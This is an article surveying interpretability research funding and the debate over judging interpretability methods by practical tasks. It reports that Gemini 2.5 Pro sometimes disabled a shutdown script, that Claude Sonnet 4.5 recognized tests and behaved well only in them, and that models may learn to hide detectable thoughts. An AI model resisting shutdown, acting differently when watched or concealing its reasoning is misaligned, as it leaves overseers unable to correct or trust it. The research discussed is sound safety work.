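In November 2025 the team had only three people investigating grants. If they made $140 million in grants that year, each was responsible for about $47 million on average. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals because it had too few grantmakers. The rejection of a project, or a small number of grants for a subject, may therefore be weak evidence of low quality.

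Mendel gave a similar explanation for gaps in the team's strategy. If the team was not funding some kind of work, there was a good chance that it had no time to think about that work or lacked the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones. Lack of expertise was also part of why Open Philanthropy set a high bar for more transparent architectures. A new grantmaker who knew that subject well might have changed which designs the team would fund.

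The team wanted to hire three or four more people but doubted it would find enough good candidates. It was looking for people who could succeed as researchers, most of whom would rather stay in research. Mendel was the only candidate still under consideration when he received his offer. Another commenter on the post suggested regranting, in which a funder gives researchers money to distribute while they keep their jobs. This commenter had sent the funder a list of about ten possible grantmakers and said many of them would be interested in regranting.

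By 2026 Coefficient Giving had sped up its procedures. A typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. But staff time remained the main limit on its work.

This shortage probably makes large grants more attractive than calls like the one in 2025. If a typical academic project costs $500,000, the $160 million for Resolution would pay for 320 of them, but the funder would have to compare far more than 320 proposals to choose them. One large grant needs more careful investigation than one small proposal, but surely not hundreds of times as much work. Small interpretability projects may therefore struggle to be considered even as the funder's budget grows quickly.

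### Whether the call reopened

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have updated or reopened the call by December 2026. In July 2026, Open Philanthropy's page for the call still listed the 2025 closing dates. In August, the guide still had its 2025 text, under a notice that some content might be outdated.

The funder considered reopening the call. In a job notice of November 2025, it mentioned "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year. With more staff, it hoped to update the call periodically and keep it open for longer, perhaps permanently. A year later, MATS told prospective fellows that they might write a section of a future call under a mentor's guidance. Writing a section usually requires a slow review of the literature and conversations with many outside experts.

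Newer research has made parts of the guide outdated, including its doubts about probes and its suggestion to build on attribution-based parameter decomposition. An update would need to cover that research.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving also opened Project Tailwind, which seeks and funds people who want to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. It could suit someone planning a new interpretability organization, but it does not replace the 2025 call, under which a university researcher could apply for $50,000.

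### The Schmidt Sciences call

Schmidt Sciences, a research funder backed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, ran a call for interpretability proposals with a deadline of 26 May 2026. It offered grants of $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, and applicants could ask to use its computing resources. The program is a pilot, and Schmidt Sciences may invest much more if the results are promising.

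This call had a single goal, compared with Open Philanthropy's eight interpretability areas. It asked for methods that detect deceptive behavior in language models and steer the models' reasoning to eliminate it. It defined deceptive behavior as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. The pharmacist's lie detector would fit this call.

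The definition also makes such a detector hard to test. A false answer about two drugs counts as deceptive only if the model represents the correct answer, and researchers cannot use the detector itself to establish that. They might ask the model the same question many times in neutral settings. If it nearly always answers correctly there but gives a false answer to a customer who seems to want reassurance, it probably represents the correct answer. Other behaviors that Schmidt Sciences listed, such as leaving out relevant information or being agreeable at the expense of the truth, would be harder to label this way.

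Most of the eight areas qualified for Schmidt Sciences funding only if the work helped catch or prevent deception. Schmidt Sciences excluded research on SAE training objectives that did not test their effect on monitoring or steering. It also excluded capability elicitation, adversarial robustness and general-purpose auditing unless a project explicitly assessed its effect on monitoring, steering or evaluating deception. A method for merging split SAE features, for example, could have qualified on its own merits in Open Philanthropy's feature-finding area, but Schmidt Sciences would have required it to help catch or prevent deception.

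The two funders also treated baselines differently. In its applications area, Open Philanthropy did not require white-box methods to outperform the baselines they were compared with. Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that outperform baselines lacking access to a model's weights. For steering, it was especially interested in methods that beat both prompting and ordinary finetuning. It also wanted these methods to work in realistic tests on text the model itself produces, without unintended side effects.

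That is a demanding standard, given the side effects that Yang and colleagues measured. Schmidt Sciences invited negative results, but only strong ones, showing that black-box finetuning consistently outperforms any steering method inspired by interpretability. To show this, a project would have to test a wide range of steering methods, not just its own, and tune each as carefully as the finetuning.

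## Should interpretability be judged by tasks?

Schmidt Sciences and, in some areas, Open Philanthropy treated performance on a task as good evidence about an interpretability method. Researchers disagree about how far this is true. The answer affects who gets funded, because work on reverse-engineering small networks may not help with any practical task for years.

### The argument for tasks

The argument for judging interpretability by tasks is that researchers have had trouble checking claims about what happens inside a model, and they can check a method by testing whether it does a task better than a strong rival. On this view, a method that beats strong rivals probably rests on an understanding of something important in the model.

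Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) makes the fullest case for working this way. The company's interpretability team used to try to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now chooses a goal that would help people prepare for much more capable AI, then picks a "proxy task" that it can measure in today's models to track progress toward that goal. If the goal is to detect deception in future systems, the task might be to detect when a current model lies about having faked a test. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only if those fail.

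The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had helped reverse-engineer the modular addition network. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda expected interpretability to provide only a partial understanding of models, with other safety techniques filling the gaps.

The Google DeepMind team's work on SAEs shows why claims about internals are hard to check. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them mainly by reconstruction error. Zero error would have been a clear success, but nobody knew how much it mattered to reduce the error without eliminating it. The team now thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable. It learned far more by testing them on tasks. SAEs did poorly at probing and unlearning, but well at revealing things in models that nobody had thought to look for.

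The team's main example of a good task comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior in these tests had fallen to zero because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a steering vector for test recognition from a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them.

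The example is impressive but doesn't fully meet the funder's criterion for applied work, because Google DeepMind does not report a comparison with a black-box method. It argues that realistic test scenarios are hard to write, partly because the model can recognize text written by a language model, and says it can't think of a method likely to beat steering. The vector could also have caused the misbehavior instead of revealing it, if the direction for test awareness overlaps with concepts related to misalignment. The team doubts this happened but thinks it is important to check.

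### Checks that need no practical task

Even if claims about internals are hard to check, there may be ways to check them other than practical tasks. Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, defended full understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after DeepMind's post. He thinks researchers can measure progress toward full understanding directly.

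One of Gao's measures tests the description of a feature. Researchers predict the feature's activations from the description alone, put the predictions into the model in place of the real values, and measure how much worse the model performs. If removing a feature raises a model's loss from 3.0 to 3.5, but replacing it with values predicted from the description "active on the names of blood thinners" raises the loss only to 3.1, the description accounts for 80 percent of the feature's effect. Another measure, causal scrubbing, tests a proposed circuit by swapping activations wherever the proposal implies the swap should make no difference.

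Gao concedes that the strictest available measures give every existing technique a score of zero. Researchers therefore use weaker measures and try to make them stricter over time. This creates a bad incentive, because a circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive in a paper than an earlier circuit that passed an easier one. Gao wants the field to value rigor more, though that change would be hard to bring about.

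Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, had proposed a similar test in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to the funder's 2021 call. To show that they understand part of a network, researchers would replace it with code they wrote themselves. Olah and collaborators had tried this on neurons that detect curves in an image network. Setting those neurons to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3 percent, and a handwritten replacement recovered half the loss. Christiano considered this the right approach but weak evidence, because the sample was small and even a crude approximation might have recovered as much if zeroing the neurons was unusually harmful. A replacement that worked at least as well as the original would have been much more convincing.

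Such tests also have philosophical support. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question, and that explanations in this field should be falsifiable.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Google DeepMind counts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. It asks only that researchers not state the result purely in interpretability's own concepts. Christiano's test would probably qualify, because it predicts the accuracy of the whole network.

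They differ more over which models are worth studying. Google DeepMind holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because researchers may end up studying quirks that larger models don't share. Gao expects researchers to learn from small models how to understand larger ones. For example, he thinks an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. The research on modular addition gives each side some support, since Llama uses waves to add numbers, as the toy network does, but handles months with a different algorithm.

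### Whether winning requires understanding

The weakest part of the argument is the idea that successful methods depend on understanding. Google DeepMind's team doesn't rely on this idea. The team says the researchers who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a highly incomplete understanding of the model, and classifies their work as using model internals rather than as interpretability.

Researchers can also gain understanding without using a model's internals. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of math problems and had been told that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script first, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and guessed that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or comply. When they changed the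 prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. This explanation may not extend to other companies' models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh's later reply to DeepMind, builds on the difference between outperforming other methods and understanding a model. White-box projects require the extra work of studying a model's internals, but are compared with black-box methods that don't. Projects survive if they do well enough in this comparison to justify the extra work, whether or not they produce understanding. Yogesh points to tools that describe activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the model that writes the descriptions may describe thoughts that the monitored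 model never had. Yogesh concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding or to improving a metric.

Yogesh is right that success on a task is poor evidence of understanding, and Marks made much the same point about probes. But researchers can pursue both task performance and understanding. SAEs performed worse than simple probes as classifiers, yet the DeepMind team still values them for discovery because it judged the two uses separately. Researchers can also choose tasks that are hard to do well without understanding, such as predicting how a model will respond to an untried intervention.

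### Methods that lose today

A method might perform worse than prompting now and still become necessary once models can mislead the people examining them. Suppose a pharmacy asks its AI assistant, after each answer, whether the answer was true. This exposes 90 percent of the assistant's lies, while a probe catches 75 percent with the same false alarm rate, so the pharmacy sensibly chooses the question. If a later model learns to stick to its lies, the question might expose only 10 percent of them while the probe still catches 70 percent. A comparison on today's model would then have favored the method that works worse on the later one.

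Gao makes this argument with an analogy from programming. Programmers who print a few values at a time learn little from each attempt. When they switch to a debugger, which lets them inspect a running program, they often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Looking inside a model matters most when different explanations predict the same behavior, such as that the model is honest or that it is pretending to be. Gao adds that future systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so researchers cannot tell when a safety method will stop working unless they know why it works.

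Christiano saw early warning as the simplest benefit of interpretability. With a reasonably complete account of a model's thinking, people could see if it behaved well only because they were watching. Even a partial account could help settle disputes about when models become dangerous. Such a warning is valuable even if the method that produces it can't help fix the model, so a benchmark of steering or unlearning would miss much of the method's value.

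The DeepMind team's own main example is the best evidence for this objection. Anthropic's ordinary tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misalignment, and researchers had to change the model's activations to find any. *AuditBench* is evidence against the objection, since black-box tools did best there even on models trained not to confess. Together, these results suggest that the value of white-box methods depends on how a model conceals its behavior. A model that hides one trait when questioned may still reveal it when continuing a document, but a model that recognizes every test is harder to catch with black-box tools.

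People can also use this objection to defend useless methods, because anyone can claim that a method will be needed later. Researchers who make this claim should say under what conditions the rival method will fail, then test both methods under the closest available approximation of those conditions. Google DeepMind suggests imitating the study of a superhuman system by having researchers show a model's outputs only to a weaker model, without reading them themselves. Where no good approximation exists, as with future models that might reason in vectors instead of text, the team would usually wait. Waiting could leave little time to develop a method if the danger arrives soon after the first models it can be tested on.

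White-box methods may not stay reliable either. Christiano warned that if developers train a model to avoid thoughts they can detect, the model will learn to hide those thoughts. One comment on Gao's post argues that this favors ambitious interpretability, because partial methods give developers a signal to optimize against, which encourages concealment, whereas a deep understanding would help them correct the cause and might be harder to evade. This is plausible, but nobody yet understands a capable model deeply enough to test it properly.

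### Shortcuts and curiosity

Any fixed task can reward shortcuts. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every case of strategic deception. The team proposes to keep looking for ways the task and the real goal diverge, test on different data, and replace the task when it no longer tracks the goal. This makes shortcuts harder to exploit, but benchmarks are useful partly because they let researchers compare results, which is difficult when the task keeps changing.

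Tasks can also distort research in progress. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Several vectors stopped it from mentioning tests without increasing its rate of blackmail, so the researchers had to explore further to understand why. They could not have used the rate of misbehavior as a target, because they could have raised it simply by making the model worse.

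Another project that Lindsey supervised began with a vague question about what "the Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays, is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. That finding let them set a concrete task, such as testing whether holding the activations high along that direction makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks. Google DeepMind aims for about two weeks of free exploration and recommends at most one extension, so following its advice strictly might have ended this project early. The team replies that Lindsey's group has early access to new models and unusually good judgment about which leads to follow, and that most researchers need stricter limits because they have neither.

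One commenter on DeepMind's post objected more broadly that nobody can predict the benefits of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work with a plan to produce benefits within ten years. The commenter later named mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms, as one of only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good, because it tries to do something principled. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from smaller improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from AI without a deep theory of intelligence.

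Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for a funding policy, because we remember few of the people whose curiosity led nowhere. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it. But it claims that too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. Whether this is true depends on how researchers now divide their time, which the team admits it finds hard to judge for ambitious reverse engineering.

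### Whether full understanding is possible

Some skeptics doubt that mechanistic interpretability will be useful by any standard. An earlier critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, said that a popular technique for highlighting the important parts of an image seemed to have no users in industry. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behavior because the research rested on a flawed basic assumption. They contrasted DeepMind's retreat from SAEs with the optimism of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

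The skeptics' verdict is too harsh if it covers partial understanding. In one project that the DeepMind team supervised, researchers found SAE features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent answers about unfamiliar subjects or decline easy questions about familiar ones. This helps explain why models make things up. The skeptics' case is stronger against complete reverse engineering, which even the DeepMind team regards as far out of reach.

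One reason for doubt is that faithful explanations may become too complex to be useful as models grow. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, whose complexity has not discouraged biologists. This comparison supports the goal of partial understanding at least as well as the goal of full understanding, since doctors use many treatments without fully understanding even a single cell.

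A comment on Gao's post gives a more specific reason. No person could hold all the details of a large model in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Researchers can seek less certain answers, but they then run into "self-repair". When they disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, which can make an important part look unimportant. The commenter also wonders why anyone who settles for less certain answers would still call the approach ambitious.

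Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. As evidence of progress, he compares two circuits for behaviors of roughly similar complexity. The 2022 circuit for names in GPT-2 small includes more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and does not explain the MLP layers. A circuit in a weight-sparse model may need only about six channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the progress, because OpenAI trained the weight-sparse models to be easy to interpret, whereas GPT-2 is an ordinary model. Gao acknowledges this difference but expects that researchers can extend the technique to existing models.

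### Kludges, new ideas and the criticism on the forum

Open Philanthropy applied different standards to different kinds of work, which ranged from "useful kludges" to new ideas. It required strong baselines for a new probe, but not for a toy model or a new way of finding features. This division is sensible, because a claim that a method is useful has to be tested against the alternatives, while for a claim to understand a network, the test is whether the explanation is right. But claims about understanding take more expertise to judge, and Open Philanthropy had very few grantmakers.

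The commenter who regretted on the Alignment Forum that so little of the call dealt with alignment had worked on MONA, a method for building aligned systems. MONA trains a model to take steps that an overseer approves of, instead of rewarding it for their long-term results. Another researcher replied that outside funding for such methods might achieve little, because AI companies would develop them anyway if they improved products and would probably ignore them otherwise. The researcher made an exception for methods that are safer and don't reduce performance, but are so hard to develop that companies wouldn't bother without earlier work to build on. Research could also help by showing the danger of unreadable reasoning so clearly that companies would give up a slight gain in performance to avoid it, which is relevant to the area on externalizing reasoning.

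This reply is a problem for funders who award grants based on task performance. If a white-box method works better than the alternatives at something companies already need, they have good reason to pay for it themselves, as Google did with its probes for detecting misuse. Philanthropic money may matter most for methods that companies don't yet want, but those methods are the most likely to do worse than the alternatives on today's tasks.

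The original commenter defended early work on similar grounds. MONA makes models somewhat less capable, so companies have no reason to use it while simpler training works well enough. But a company that first tries it when serious problems appear will probably do it badly. Earlier practice would teach researchers how an overseer should judge steps whose benefits come later. The other researcher eventually admitted to being at least somewhat wrong. The commenter's reasoning would also justify practicing with probes and steering before anyone depends on them.

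The commenter also wanted researchers to design whole AI systems that combine several safety techniques, and to show that these systems are both capable and safe. Such a project could measure what a probe adds to a system that already has good prompts, finetuning and a second model monitoring it. The commenter knew of no work of this kind.
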